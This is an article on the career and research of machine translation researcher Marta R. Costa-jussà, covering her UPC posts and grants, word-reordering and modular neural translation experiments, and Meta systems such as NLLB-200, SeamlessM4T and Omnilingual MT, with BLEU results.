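# Marta R. Costa-jussà: career and research in machine translation, from UPC to Meta FAIR

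## Education, research posts and grants

Marta R. Costa-jussà, who has also published as Marta Ruiz Costa-jussà, is a researcher in machine translation, the translation of text or speech by computer. She earned her degrees at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC), a technical university in Barcelona, and later led a project there funded by the European Research Council (ERC). She then moved to FAIR, the Fundamental AI Research laboratory of the technology company Meta. Her earliest papers in an index of the field compiled by IIT Gandhinagar, an Indian technical university, date from 2005. The main method of machine translation changed about ten years later, so her work falls into two technical periods.

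### Basic terms of machine translation

The older translation programs applied rules that people had written by hand. UPC (2020), in its announcement of Costa-jussà's ERC grant, explained that such systems required thousands of rules and enormous dictionaries. Statistical machine translation (SMT) replaced most of that labour with estimates from data. An SMT system starts from a large collection of sentences with their human translations and estimates from it which words and short phrases correspond. From further text in the target language it estimates which sequences of words are usual there. To translate a sentence f, the system builds many candidate translations e, gives each a score, and keeps the candidate with the highest one:

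score(e, f) = λ₁h₁(e, f) + λ₂h₂(e, f) + … + λₙhₙ(e, f)

Each h is one measure of quality, such as the logarithm of a phrase's estimated probability, and each λ is the weight of that measure. Word order is a weak point of this design. Short phrases keep their internal order, but a verb that belongs at the other end of the sentence needs separate treatment.

Neural machine translation (NMT) uses a single neural network, trained end to end on translated sentences. UPC dates its use to 2014, and SMT lost its dominance at about that time. The usual design is the encoder-decoder. The encoder turns the source sentence into numbers, and the decoder generates the translation one word or word fragment at a time, using those numbers and what it has already produced.

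Both methods depend on translated text, and most languages have little of it. Researchers call a language low-resource when little text or speech is available for training. Translated text can also be scarce between two large languages. According to *Deep learning algorithms to improve machine translation*, the entry for Costa-jussà's ERC project in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, translation is much worse between Dutch and Spanish than between English and Portuguese, mainly because labelled training data is lacking. Dutch and Spanish each have plenty of text, but less that exists in both languages.

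Comparisons between systems usually rest on BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 that IBM researchers introduced in 2002. A program takes the machine's output and a human reference translation and computes what share of the output's single words also occur in the reference. It does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, giving the shares p₁ to p₄. Then:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

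B is a penalty for short output. It equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. With shares of 0.7, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25, a full-length translation scores about 42, and one that is a tenth too short scores about 37. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so a correct translation in different words can score badly. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), on which Costa-jussà is one of two technical leads, lists this failure to capture meaning among the obstacles to evaluating translation in many languages.

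### Doctorate and posts abroad

Costa-jussà took her first degree in telecommunications engineering at UPC. *Marta Ruiz Costa-jussà* (Barcelona Technology School, 2019), a profile from a school where she also taught, mentions the degree but not its year. She defended her doctoral thesis, *New reordering and modeling approaches for statistical machine translation* (Ruiz Costa-Jussà, 2008), at UPC on 17 September 2008. The thesis dealt mainly with the word-order problem, and José A. R. Fonollosa supervised it. José B. Mariño chaired the committee and Lluís Màrquez was its secretary. Both were professors who, by UPC's account, helped to lead the university's translation research from 2002 on. The other members were Carmen García Mateo, Philipp Koehn, one of the originators of phrase-based SMT, and Holger Schwenk, a specialist in the kind of language model tested in one part of the thesis.

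Several short biographies describe Costa-jussà's posts after her doctorate. UPC's *The researcher Marta Ruiz Costa-Jussà, winner of the Google Faculty Research Awards* (2020) lists six outside UPC: LIMSI-CNRS, a French public research laboratory in the Paris area; the Barcelona Media innovation centre; the University of São Paulo; the Institute for Infocomm Research (I2R) in Singapore; an institute in Mexico; and the University of Edinburgh. The other biographies list the posts in the same order, with occasional omissions, and give no years. Grant records provide exact dates for São Paulo, approximate dates for Singapore and a single date when she was at Barcelona Media.

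The São Paulo post was a visiting position from 6 May to 30 November 2012, according to *Semantic driven automated post-editing for Brazilian Portuguese*, a page in the grants database of FAPESP, the São Paulo state research foundation. Renata Wassermann of the university's Institute of Mathematics and Statistics held the grant. Costa-jussà worked on machine translation of search queries, so that a person could search in Portuguese for a passage in an English video, or the reverse. Queries are hard to translate because they give a system almost no context for choosing between the senses of a word. The same page gives Barcelona Media as her home institution, which places her there in the spring of 2012. It does not show when she arrived there, and the LIMSI post is undated, though every list puts it first.

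One week after the Brazilian grant ended, Costa-jussà began the Marie Curie fellowship that paid for her time in Singapore. It was an International Outgoing Fellowship, a scheme through which the European Union sent researchers outside Europe and then back to a European institution. In *Integration of Machine Translation Paradigms*, Costa-jussà (2016) names I2R as the host, with Haizhou Li and Rafael E. Banchs as supervisors, and UPC as the coordinating institution, with Fonollosa as supervisor. CORDIS lists an EU contribution of €173,212.80, payable to UPC.

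The project began on 7 December 2012, but sources differ on when it ended. Costa-jussà's paper gives 8 July 2016, while *Integration of Machine Translation Paradigms*, an entry in Up2Europe's secondary listing of EU projects, gives 28 October 2016. The paper's link for the project leads to a directory of ongoing work, so July was probably the planned end and October the final one after an extension. The project also covered the return phase, so neither date marks the end of the stay in Singapore, and by 2016 Costa-jussà was signing papers from UPC again.

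The field also changed methods during the fellowship. The fellowship plan, submitted to a 2011 call, was to combine rule-based and statistical translation for Chinese, Spanish and English. Two of the three publications in the 2016 paper's reference list follow that plan: an article on how much translation needs to combine methods, and a description of a Chinese-to-Spanish rule-based system. The third, with Fonollosa, is about neural translation from characters instead of whole words.

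The sources give no firm dates for her time in Mexico or Edinburgh. UPC's English-language notice names her Mexican employer as the National Technological Institute, which would be a different institution from the Instituto Politécnico Nacional listed in Barcelona Technology School's profile. *Marta Ruiz Costa-Jussà, awarded with a Starting Grant from the ERC* (2020), from UPC's own informatics school, FIB, also lists the National Polytechnic Institute, so the other name looks like a translation error. If the lists of her posts are chronological, as the dated posts suggest, she went to Mexico after moving to Singapore. Edinburgh is missing from the Barcelona Technology School profile of 25 March 2019 but appears in UPC's notice of 4 March 2020. She may have visited between those dates, or the profile may have used an outdated biography.

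### Fellowship, awards and the ERC grant at UPC

By March 2019 Costa-jussà was at UPC as a Ramón y Cajal fellow, under a state programme that subsidises research centres to employ people with doctorates (Agencia Estatal de Investigación, 2019). No record gives the exact start or end date of her contract. Her grant must have come from a call before 2018, because the agency made the 2018 awards on 28 November 2019, eight months after a profile had already called her a fellow. The biography attached to her talk, in *A Deep Vision of Lifelong Learning Multilingual Machine Translation*, still describes her as a Ramón y Cajal researcher at UPC and mentions the ERC grant as recent news, so she held the fellowship until at least September 2020.

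According to the 2019 profile, she had more than 100 papers and ten workshops to her credit and had taken part in 18 European and Spanish projects, leading one of them, DeepVoice. At UPC she taught in the schools of telecommunications engineering and informatics and was joint academic director of a postgraduate course on deep learning. She also belonged to TALP, the university's centre for language and speech technology.

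Google gave Costa-jussà a Faculty Research Award, a grant for university research in computing, in both the 2018 and 2019 rounds. UPC announced the second on 4 March 2020, which is why some accounts date it to 2020. Both awards were for the same project, on translation through an intermediate representation that a neural network learns and uses for all languages. UPC does not state the amount of either award.

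That idea was also the core of the proposal that won the ERC Starting Grant, which UPC announced on 4 September 2020. The project is called LUNAR, short for Lifelong UNiversal lAnguage Representation. CORDIS lists an EU contribution of €1,498,723, which covers the project's full cost, and names UPC as the only beneficiary. The grant is more than eight times the Marie Curie sum and was meant to fund a group. *LAST CALL* (Ruiz, 2020), a job advertisement that Costa-jussà posted under her first surname on 13 November 2020, offered a one-year postdoctoral position that could be extended yearly up to four years. The advertisement gives the grant's span as 2020 to 2025, but this was the original plan, and what happened to it depends on her move to Meta.

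### The move to Meta

Neither UPC's notices nor the ERC project's reports give a date for Costa-jussà's appointment at Meta. The last precisely dated evidence of her at UPC is the job advertisement from November 2020, when she was recruiting from a UPC address for work that was to last years. In July 2022 Meta's team published its paper on No Language Left Behind, a translation system for 200 languages, which listed Costa-jussà first among the individual authors. She most probably moved between those two dates. But authorship is weaker evidence than a contract, especially in her case, because she kept publishing with UPC researchers long after she started publishing with Meta's.

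CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* covers LUNAR from 1 February 2022 to 30 November 2023, but its contents do not support the inference that Costa-jussà was running the project at UPC until the end of 2023. Every publication it lists dates from 2020 or 2021, before the period began, and the US patent proposal it cites for exploiting the results is also from 2021. The report does not mention Meta or a new principal investigator, or describe a termination.

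ERC rules allow a researcher to move a grant to another eligible host in the EU or an associated country. CORDIS lists no second host for LUNAR, so the grant apparently stayed with UPC. The award was €1,498,723, but CORDIS gives no final account, so it is unknown whether the university spent all of it or whether the project ran to 2025. The absence of new publications could mean that the project slowed down when its leader left, but it could equally mean that the report's publication list was not updated.

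Her latest confirmed affiliation is with FAIR at Meta, in March 2026. The paper by Alastruey and colleagues lists the whole team's affiliation as FAIR, credits Costa-jussà and David Dale with technical leadership, and includes a Meta address for each of them.

### Recurring collaborators

Fonollosa is her longest-standing collaborator. He supervised the thesis and the European side of the Marie Curie project, and he co-wrote a paper with her on speech translation in 2024, listed on the page *Marta R. Costa-jussà* in the ACL Anthology, the field's main online archive. Mariño worked with her in the early years at UPC. Banchs worked with her both in the statistical period and in Singapore. In 2013, the first full year of the fellowship, he and Costa-jussà published an overview of hybrid translation methods with four others, listed on the Anthology's page *Rafael E. Banchs*.

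Schwenk was one of Costa-jussà's early co-authors and examined her thesis in 2008. In 2025 they co-authored, with others, a test set for summarising long documents, and in 2026 both were on the Omnilingual MT team at FAIR.

Three younger researchers stand out from the UPC group of the ERC years. Carlos Escolano was first author of the LUNAR papers on adding languages to a translation system, and wrote with Costa-jussà again in 2024 about toxic errors. Javier Ferrando studied the inner workings of language models with her, in 2021 under the ERC grant and in 2024 in a study of how one model handles verb agreement in English and Spanish. The Anthology's page *Marta Costa-jussà* lists Christine Basta as an editor, with her and others, of the proceedings of two workshops on gender bias, in 2024 and 2025.

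Belen Alastruey and Ioannis Tsiamas followed a path similar to Costa-jussà's. Both published on speech translation with members of the UPC group, and both were core contributors to Omnilingual MT at FAIR in 2026. (Alastruey is named first on that paper because the team listed core contributors alphabetically.) In 2025, Tsiamas had written a paper with Costa-jussà and Dale on character-level translation, the subject of Costa-jussà's early neural work with Fonollosa.

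Dale and Christophe Ropers are her most regular collaborators at Meta. Dale was her only co-author on the 2024 paper on BLASER 2.0, an automatic measure of translation quality for text and speech, and two years later they were joint technical leads of Omnilingual MT. Ropers co-wrote seven of the nine papers that the Anthology lists for her in 2025, on subjects from reading comprehension in Yorùbá to bias in the detection of toxic speech.

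## Translation experiments at UPC: word order, then a shared representation of languages

### Word order in statistical translation

When Costa-jussà began publishing, UPC had a statistical translation system of its own design. *Ngram-based versus Phrase-based Statistical Machine Translation* (Crego, Costa-jussà and colleagues, 2005) compared it with the more common phrase-based kind on two translation tasks. *N-gram-based Machine Translation* (Mariño, Banchs and colleagues, 2006), which lists Costa-jussà last of seven authors, then described it in full. Both kinds of system learn from sentence pairs in which a program has linked each word to its counterpart. A phrase-based system collects every pair of phrases that fits the links. UPC's system cut each sentence pair in only one way, into the smallest pieces that come in the same order in both languages, and estimated how likely each piece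 was given the pieces before it.

This design works less well when two languages order their words differently. The Spanish "helado gigante" corresponds to "huge ice-cream", and because the links between matching words cross, the two words have to stay together in one piece. If "ice-cream" occurs only in such pieces, the main model has no probability for the word on its own.

A translation system cannot practically try every word order, because ten words have 3,628,800 possible orders and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. In an October 2008 conference paper, *Computing multiple weighted reordering hypotheses for a statistical machine translation phrase-based system*, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa cite a 1999 proof that the search with unrestricted reordering is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it in a time that stays manageable as sentences get longer.

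In her doctoral thesis, Ruiz Costa-Jussà proposed two ways to restrict the search. One algorithm looks for pairs of neighbouring words that swap places in translation. The other, more ambitious method splits translation into two tasks, first predicting the word order of the target language and then substituting the words. She also tested a language model that places words in a continuous space, which gives smoother probability estimates. In addition, she tested a combination of UPC's system with a phrase-based one, in which each system scored the other's candidate translations.

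Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2006), in *Statistical Machine Reordering*, had already published the two-task idea. Their reordering system is itself a statistical translation system, but it "translates" the source language into the same language with its words in a different order. Training takes four steps:

1. A program sorts the source words into classes by statistical criteria, without any grammar. The 2006 experiments used 100 classes.
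2. A second program links the words in each pair of translated sentences.
3. From the links, the system extracts short source fragments together with the order that their words take in the translation, and replaces the words with their classes.
4. It estimates how likely each of these patterns is after the patterns before it.

Suppose the training text contains "mesa roja", translated as "red table". The reordering system stores a pattern that swaps a word in the same class as "mesa" with a following word in the same class as "roja". If "casa" shares a class with "mesa", and "blanca" with "roja", the system turns "casa blanca" into "blanca casa", which follows English word order, even if the two words never appeared together in the training text. The translation system, trained on Spanish text reordered in the same way, can then work from left to right and produce "white house".

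On Spanish-to-English translation of European Parliament speeches, with about 727,000 sentence pairs for training, reordering raised BLEU from 27.69 to 30.89. Without the classes it reached only 28.60, so most of the gain came from generalising beyond the words seen in training. On a small set of Chinese and English travel phrases, the best system without the method scored 43.58 and the best with it 45.97. (The Chinese scores are higher partly because each test sentence had 16 reference translations to match.)

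The 2006 method passed on a single order, and the translation system could not undo a wrong one. In 2007 Costa-jussà and Fonollosa replaced it with a word graph, a network in which each path is one possible order of the source sentence and each link carries a probability from the reordering system. The translation system combines these probabilities with its own measures before it settles on a path. Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2009), in *An Ngram-based reordering model*, compared the two versions on three language pairs, with these BLEU scores:

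| Translation into English from | No reordering | Single order | Weighted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 52.57 | 52.95 | 54.51 |
| German | 21.30 | 21.61 | 23.30 |
| Arabic | 45.00 | 46.45 | 49.35 |

For Spanish, the single order added only 0.4 BLEU, compared with 3.2 in 2006. The reason for the drop is unclear because the later test used more training text, different test sentences and a baseline that simplified Spanish word forms. Still, 3.2 is probably not the typical gain. The graph did better throughout, but it lengthened translation time by about half for Spanish and German and roughly doubled it for Arabic. A conventional search that tried reorderings within a window of five words took nine times as long as the graph on Arabic and scored only 46.28.

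According to the 2008 paper, the graph helped because the translation system kept the reordering system's first choice in only about 51.5% of cases, but chose one of its ten best in about 88%. Swaps of two neighbouring words, as in "casa blanca", made up about half of the roughly 2,000 reorderings in the test. Long moves are possible in principle, and German verbs move across up to five words in the 2009 paper. But Costa-jussà and Fonollosa acknowledge that a long pattern of classes rarely matches a new sentence.

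### Catalan and Spanish under three methods

Catalan and Spanish have nearly the same word order, so a comparison of translations between them depends on word choice and grammar. In *Automatic and human evaluation study of a rule-based and a statistical Catalan-Spanish*, Costa-jussà, Farrús and colleagues (2010) tested two free web systems, the Catalan government's rule-based Translendium and UPC's statistical system, which also used some hand-written rules. The test sentences came from news sources and from a company that supplies medical phrases for doctors and patients. Ten bilingual judges each compared 200 pairs of translations for each direction and type of text, without seeing a reference translation. The paper lists Costa-jussà's affiliation as Barcelona Media, so she was there at least two years before the date in the Brazilian grant record.

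| Direction and text | BLEU, rule-based | BLEU, statistical | Judgements in favour of rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to Catalan, news | 85.97 | 86.54 | 48% |
| Spanish to Catalan, medical | 56.30 | 56.66 | 48% |
| Catalan to Spanish, news | 87.81 | 88.58 | 56% |
| Catalan to Spanish, medical | 53.31 | 55.34 | 69% |

The statistical system had the higher BLEU score in every row. The judges also preferred it for translation into Catalan, but only narrowly, and the paper does not explain how its percentages treat ties, which the judges could also record. For translation into Spanish they preferred the rule-based system, most strongly on the medical text, where the statistical system had its largest BLEU lead.

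Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that errors from statistical systems bother readers more because they are unexpected and follow no pattern. In one of the paper's examples, the Catalan source means that there has to be supply for everyone, but one system rendered the noun "oferta" as "ofrecida", a participle meaning "offered". BLEU penalizes only one wrong word and the few word sequences containing it, even though the Spanish sentence no longer makes sense. The paper also notes that automatic scores match human judgement better when the systems being compared share a core technology. By that standard, BLEU is better evidence for the reordering experiments, which changed one part of a statistical system, than for comparisons between different methods.

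Early neural translation systems were limited by a fixed vocabulary. In *Character-based Neural Machine Translation*, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2016) computed the vector for each source word from its characters, so the encoder could represent words it had not seen in training. On German and English, their plain neural system scored about the same as a phrase-based one. The character-based version scored about 1.5 BLEU higher than the plain neural system when translating into English and 3 higher into German. The target vocabulary remained limited to 90,000 words.

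The following year Costa-jussà (2017), in *Why Catalan-Spanish Neural Machine Translation?*, compared all three methods on Catalan and Spanish. The rule-based system was Apertium, an open-source program. The phrase-based and neural systems learned from ten years of *El Periódico*, a bilingual newspaper, with about 180 million words. The study tested all three on sentences from the same newspaper and on medical phrases from the company that had supplied the 2010 study. These are the BLEU scores:

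| Direction and text | Rule-based | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan to Spanish, newspaper | 75.20 | 81.80 | 83.01 |
| Spanish to Catalan, newspaper | 70.15 | 84.24 | 86.31 |
| Catalan to Spanish, medical | 50.53 | 57.20 | 52.10 |
| Spanish to Catalan, medical | 50.41 | 49.67 | 47.63 |

The neural system did better on the newspaper text but worse on the medical phrases. Its serious medical errors included turning "ask for a report" into "summarise a report" and leaving out the word for bleeding in a sentence about a patient who had bled. On the newspaper text, it handled gender agreement and words with several meanings better, though it regularly dropped the article at the start of a sentence.

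These BLEU scores depend heavily on how closely the test text resembles the training text, so a single score is a poor guide to which method to adopt. The 2017 study also had no panel of judges, only the author's reading of examples. The 1.2 BLEU lead over the phrase-based system in the first row is weak evidence of what readers would prefer, since a system with a lead of 2 BLEU clearly lost in human evaluation in 2010.

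Even after neural translation had matured, it did not outperform statistical translation on every language pair. In *The TALP-UPC System for the WMT Similar Language Task*, Biesialska, Guardia and Costa-jussà (2019) found that the statistical system scored 6 BLEU points higher than the neural one between Spanish and Portuguese, while the neural system scored 2 points higher between Czech and Polish.

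### LUNAR and the universal representation

All these systems translated between two languages at a time, so covering N languages would take N × (N − 1) systems, one for each direction. LUNAR proposed a universal representation that would let any decoder work with any encoder. Each language would then need one encoder and one decoder, or 2N modules in all. Ten languages would take 20 modules instead of 90 systems.

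The shared encoder-decoder, the standard multilingual design since about 2017, already needed fewer networks because it uses one for all languages. The case for separate modules therefore depends less on their number than on how easily a language can be added later. Adding a language to a shared network normally requires retraining all of it, each new alphabet enlarges its vocabulary, and translation quality can fall for the languages with the most data.

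The UPC group first tried to impose a common representation. In *From bilingual to multilingual Neural-based Machine Translation by Incremental Training*, Escolano, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2019) added an "interlingual loss", a training objective that makes the encoders' outputs for the same sentence more similar. It improved translation by up to 2.8 BLEU on tasks with little data, but reduced it by about as much on a larger dataset. The method also required the same sentences in every language.

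Escolano, Costa-jussà and colleagues (2021) dropped that objective in *Multilingual Machine Translation*. Their program trains on each translation direction in turn. For German to French, it runs a batch of translated sentences through the German encoder and the French decoder, then adjusts those two modules. For German to Spanish, it uses the same German encoder with the Spanish decoder. The modules share no parameters, but the German encoder has to produce numbers that three different decoders can use, which makes the representations compatible.

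To add Russian, the group needed only sentences translated between Russian and one language already in the system, and they used English. They trained a new Russian encoder with the existing English decoder, which they froze so that training could not change it. The Russian encoder therefore had to learn to produce output that the English decoder could already use. They trained the Russian decoder in the same way, with the English encoder frozen. The system could then translate between Russian and German, French or Spanish without training on any examples of those language pairs, which researchers call zero-shot translation.

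The four initial languages were English, German, French and Spanish, with 2 million sentences from the European Parliament. The Russian-English data had 1 million sentences, and the test set was news text. The paper's summary gives an average advantage of 3.28 BLEU over the shared encoder-decoder, but that figure covers only the two directions between Russian and English. A longer version, Escolano, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2022), in *Multilingual Machine Translation*, corrects it to 3.4. Adding Russian took one day, while retraining the shared system took a week. The new modules also beat a system trained only on Russian and English by about 1.1 BLEU in each direction, so they benefited from the frozen English modules.

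Elsewhere the separate modules had little or no advantage. They were 0.4 BLEU ahead on average between the initial languages and about 1.3 behind in zero-shot translation. The tables in the 2022 paper also show that retraining the shared system with Russian improved its translation between the initial languages. The separate modules were frozen, so adding Russian could neither harm nor improve them. After retraining, the shared system beat them in 10 of the 12 directions between the initial languages, by about 0.5 BLEU on average.

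The modular system was far more robust to later training than the shared one. When Escolano and colleagues trained both further on only Russian and English, the shared system's German-to-English score fell from 26.25 to 3.38, while the modular system's rose from 24.54 to 26.25. This is strong evidence that the project earned the word "lifelong" in its name, although further training on German and English caused no such drop in either system.

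In the 2022 paper, the modular system failed to translate between the other languages, scoring below 0.4 BLEU, when its initial training used only pairs that included English. Adding the pairs that included a second language brought the directions still missing from training within 2.4 to 3.9 BLEU of training on all pairs. The need for pairs without English is a restriction, since many languages have little translated text except with English, but it applies only to the languages in the initial training, not to those added later.

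Another experiment tested directly whether the representation was universal. The group trained a classifier on the English encoder's output to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested the classifier on output from the other encoders. On Russian it was right 38.94% of the time, not far above the third expected from guessing. With the shared system, it was right 55.98% of the time. The Russian encoder had evidently learned to produce what the English decoder needed for translation, but without representing meaning in the same way as the English encoder.

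In *Enabling Zero-shot Multilingual Spoken Language Translation with Language-Specific Encoders and Decoders* (2020), Escolano, Costa-jussà and colleagues tried the same idea on speech, a harder test. They used recordings of TED talks to train an encoder for spoken English with a frozen text decoder. With an adapter, a small extra layer between the two, their system came within 0.3 BLEU of a conventional direct system for German, French and Spanish. But adding the adapter to the conventional system improved it too, giving it a lead of 0.9 to 1.8 BLEU. Transcribing the speech first and then translating the text scored higher still.

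Translations into languages absent from the speech training scored from about 8 to 14.5 BLEU with the adapter. A version trained only to transcribe English still translated into French, scoring 10.85 BLEU without the adapter. That score is remarkable for a system trained without examples of translated speech, but too low for most uses. When Escolano and colleagues plotted the representations of 820 sentences, English and German text overlapped while speech lay well apart, and the adapter hardly moved it.

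The project's report on CORDIS emphasises the gains over the shared system and the ability to add languages, and mentions that separate modules showed less gender bias, but it omits the zero-shot deficit. Under the proposal, the universal representation was to be an explicit objective of the architecture, but the main method succeeded after the group had removed such an objective. A preprint of that method dates from April 2020, five months before UPC announced the grant, so the funding did not produce the idea or its first results.

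The text experiments covered only five languages, all European and all with at least a million training sentences. Five languages give 20 translation directions and require 10 modules, too few to show how the method would behave with the hundreds of languages in Meta's later systems. The experiments also did not test whether the method could make up for missing data, as proposed, because none of the five is a low-resource language. Escolano and colleagues left tests on more varied scripts, such as Chinese and Arabic, to future work.

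## Translation for hundreds of languages at Meta

### No Language Left Behind

At Meta, Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues turned to the low-resource languages that LUNAR's experiments had left out. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) presents their system, NLLB-200, which translates between any two of 202 languages. In 2024 they published a shorter account, *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages*, in *Nature*. They count a language as low-resource if it has fewer than a million sentences paired with translations in another language, and by their count such languages outnumber the others by three to one.

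For many small languages, the Bible is the main translated text. The team therefore searched the web for sentences that happen to be translations of each other, in three steps:

1. A classifier sorted web text by language, using short sequences of characters.
2. An encoder turned each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with the same meaning have similar numbers in any language. An existing encoder, LASER, covered 93 languages. Retraining it would have meant encoding all the collected text again, so the team trained separate "student" encoders, for 148 languages, to imitate its output.
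3. A program compared sentences across languages and kept the pairs with a high enough score.

The score for a sentence x and a possible translation y is:

score(x, y) = cos(x, y) / m(x, y)

Here cos measures how similar the two lists of numbers are, with a maximum of 1, and m is the average similarity of x and y to their four nearest neighbours in the other language. The team found that a threshold of 1.06 worked best for most languages. A pair with a similarity of 0.80 passes if m is 0.75, because the score is 1.07, but fails if m is 0.78. Dividing by m lowers the scores of stock phrases that resemble many sentences without translating any of them.

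The search produced more than 1.1 billion new sentence pairs. The team also used back-translation, in which a machine translates existing text to create more training pairs. Together, these additions raised the chrF++ score by 12.5 points for translation into English from the languages with the least data. This score also runs from 0 to 100, but it compares sequences of characters as well as words, so a word with the right stem and the wrong ending still earns some credit.

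Unlike LUNAR, which has separate modules, NLLB-200 is a single network. It has 54.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A quarter of its feed-forward layers contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and each word fragment is sent to two of them. After training, the last decoder layers used similar experts for related languages, while the last encoder layers used similar experts for all languages. To stop the network from memorising its smallest datasets, the team introduced some language pairs late in training and randomly blocked the output of experts. In one experiment, these two measures raised the chrF++ score for translation into English from 52.5 to 56.4 for very low-resource languages, but lowered it from 64.0 to 61.4 for high-resource languages.

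To test the system, the team built FLORES-200, a test set for which translators put the same English sentences into more than 200 languages. It can be used to score translations in over 40,000 directions. A language passed once independent raters agreed with 90% of its reference translations, which took 119 days on average.

NLLB-200 scored 24.0 on spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits text in the same way for every language. The headline result is that this was 44% higher than the 16.7 scored by DeltaLM, the best earlier system. The comparison covers only the 101 languages of an older test set, because no earlier system supported the rest. It is therefore evidence that adding about a hundred languages didn't harm the existing ones, but it doesn't measure quality in the new ones. Human raters also scored 55 translation directions on XSTS, a five-point scale for how well a translation preserves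 meaning, with 3 as the threshold for acceptability. The mean was 4.26, and 38 directions scored above 4.

Costa-jussà and colleagues trained a system much smaller than NLLB-200 only for Arabic varieties, English and French. It scored 31.8 spBLEU from French into the Arabic varieties, compared with 21.1 for NLLB-200, although NLLB-200 did better in 17 of the 28 directions. Four months after its launch, NLLB-200 was the third most used translation engine among Wikipedia editors, with 3.8% of published translations.

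### Author order and credit

Researchers often cite this work as "Costa-jussà et al.", and *The Net Speaks in Many Tongues*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, also credits it to her and her colleagues. The preprint's author list starts with the collective name "NLLB Team", followed by 38 people in three groups. According to the author note, the people in the first group contributed equally and appear in alphabetical order. Costa-jussà's surname comes first among the 14 in that group, so citations that omit the collective name credit the work to her "et al."

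Costa-jussà's place in the first group of names is somewhat informative, because ten other contributors, beginning with Bapi Akula, are listed after that group. The research and engineering leaders form a separate group at the end, which includes Angela Fan, the research and project lead and corresponding author, but not Costa-jussà. The contribution statement credits Costa-jussà with the analysis, mitigation and interpretability of toxicity, the documentation sheets for data and models, and research on ethics. Her part may have been larger, because the statement mentions each person only once, even those who worked in several areas. Nothing in it suggests that she designed the model or led the project.

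### SeamlessM4T

NLLB-200 handles only text. Speech translation usually relied on a cascade of three programs that transcribed the speech, translated the text and read the result aloud, each passing its errors on to the next. *SeamlessM4T* (Barrault, Chung and colleagues, 2023) replaced the cascade with a single model of 2.3 billion parameters. The model translates speech in 100 languages into English text or speech, and translates from English into text in 95 languages and speech in 35. The team first trained it on a million hours of speech without transcripts, then on 406,000 hours paired with text or translations, some of which they had matched automatically, as in NLLB. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

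On the Fleurs test set, SeamlessM4T beat the best earlier direct system by 4.2 BLEU for speech into English text. According to the paper's abstract, it beat strong cascades by 1.3 BLEU for text output and 2.6 for speech output. The cascade had won in UPC's 2020 experiments, so this was a real change, but only for translation into English. Out of English, the new model matched the cascades. The size of its advantage over a two-stage cascade on another test, CVSS, is uncertain, because the paper gives it as 58% in the abstract and 50% in the introduction.

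Human raters gave SeamlessM4T's translations from English a mean XSTS score above 4 in all 24 languages they assessed. Its translations into English were significantly better than those of Whisper, OpenAI's speech model, for 7 of 24 languages. On written text, SeamlessM4T matched a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB when translating into English and beat it by about 1 chrF++ point when translating from English, so adding speech did not visibly reduce the quality of text translation.

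Costa-jussà is the corresponding author of this paper and belongs to its leadership group, with nearly twenty others. This is a more senior recorded role than she had on NLLB. Her name is less visible, though, because the author list again begins with an alphabetical group of equal contributors, and the paper is usually cited as "Barrault et al."

### The two designs of Omnilingual MT

Meta introduced Omnilingual MT on 17 March 2026, according to *Meta Targets 1,600 Languages in AI Translation*, an article in the trade publication Slator. The project extends NLLB's aim to 1,600 languages with two kinds of model, both built on Llama 3, Meta's general language model. Their training data include Bible translations in about 1,600 languages and web text in more than 2,000. The team also commissioned new material, called MeDLEy. Linguists wrote short texts covering a wide range of grammatical features,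 and translators put them into 109 low-resource languages.

Llama's vocabulary was a handicap because it split words from unfamiliar languages into many fragments. Alastruey and colleagues doubled the vocabulary to 256,000 entries, which cut the average sentence in 212 languages from 80.7 fragments to 44.8. In a test on a small model, the change raised the chrF++ score for translation out of English from 17.8 to 22.5.

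OMT-LLaMA keeps Llama's design, a single network that continues a text, so it translates by continuing a request to translate. The team trained it further on monolingual text and translated pairs, then on examples of instructions and answers, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded translations scoring well on automatic measures. The model comes in sizes of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It can also use similar translated sentences from a database as examples. At sentence level, this added 2.3 chrF++ points for translation directions with at least 30,000 database entries, but only 0.5 for those with fewer.

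OMT-NLLB, with 3 billion parameters, is an encoder-decoder and closer in spirit to LUNAR. It starts from OmniSONAR, an encoder that places sentences from 1,600 languages in a shared space, where translations of one another lie close together. Training has three stages:

1. With the encoder frozen, the decoder learns to translate. It also learns to reconstruct sentences in a single language from their position in the shared space, which needs no translated text. Adding this second task improved 105 of the 114 languages that received such data, and the average gain was 5.2 chrF++.
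2. A whole sentence squeezed into one position loses detail, so the team gives the decoder access to the encoder's output for every word fragment. The encoder stays frozen while the decoder adapts.
3. The team trains both parts together on translated pairs.

On FLORES+, the current version of FLORES-200, the full procedure raised the average from 47.5 to 50.9 chrF++. The model accepts all 1,600 languages but produces only about 250.

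The contribution statements describe how the two technical leads, Costa-jussà and Dale, divided the work. Dale devised the further training of Llama, led the strategy for the family of models and coordinated the engineering. Costa-jussà directed the evaluation overall, and the statements call her the "main driver" of the new test set, the human rating method, the automatic quality measure BLASER 3 and the toxicity classifier OmniTOX. Others did much of the building. For example, Ioannis Tsiamas led the development of BLASER 3, and Belen Alastruey designed and led OMT-NLLB.

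### From FLORES-200 to BOUQuET

By then FLORES-200 had become the standard test for translation into and out of small languages, so its faults mattered more. Alastruey and colleagues object that its text covers only three domains (Wikipedia, travel guides and news) and that its English sentences often lack the context translators need. English "you", for instance, doesn't show whether the speaker is addressing one person or several, or how formally. They also consider the test prone to contamination, where a model has seen the test sentences in training.

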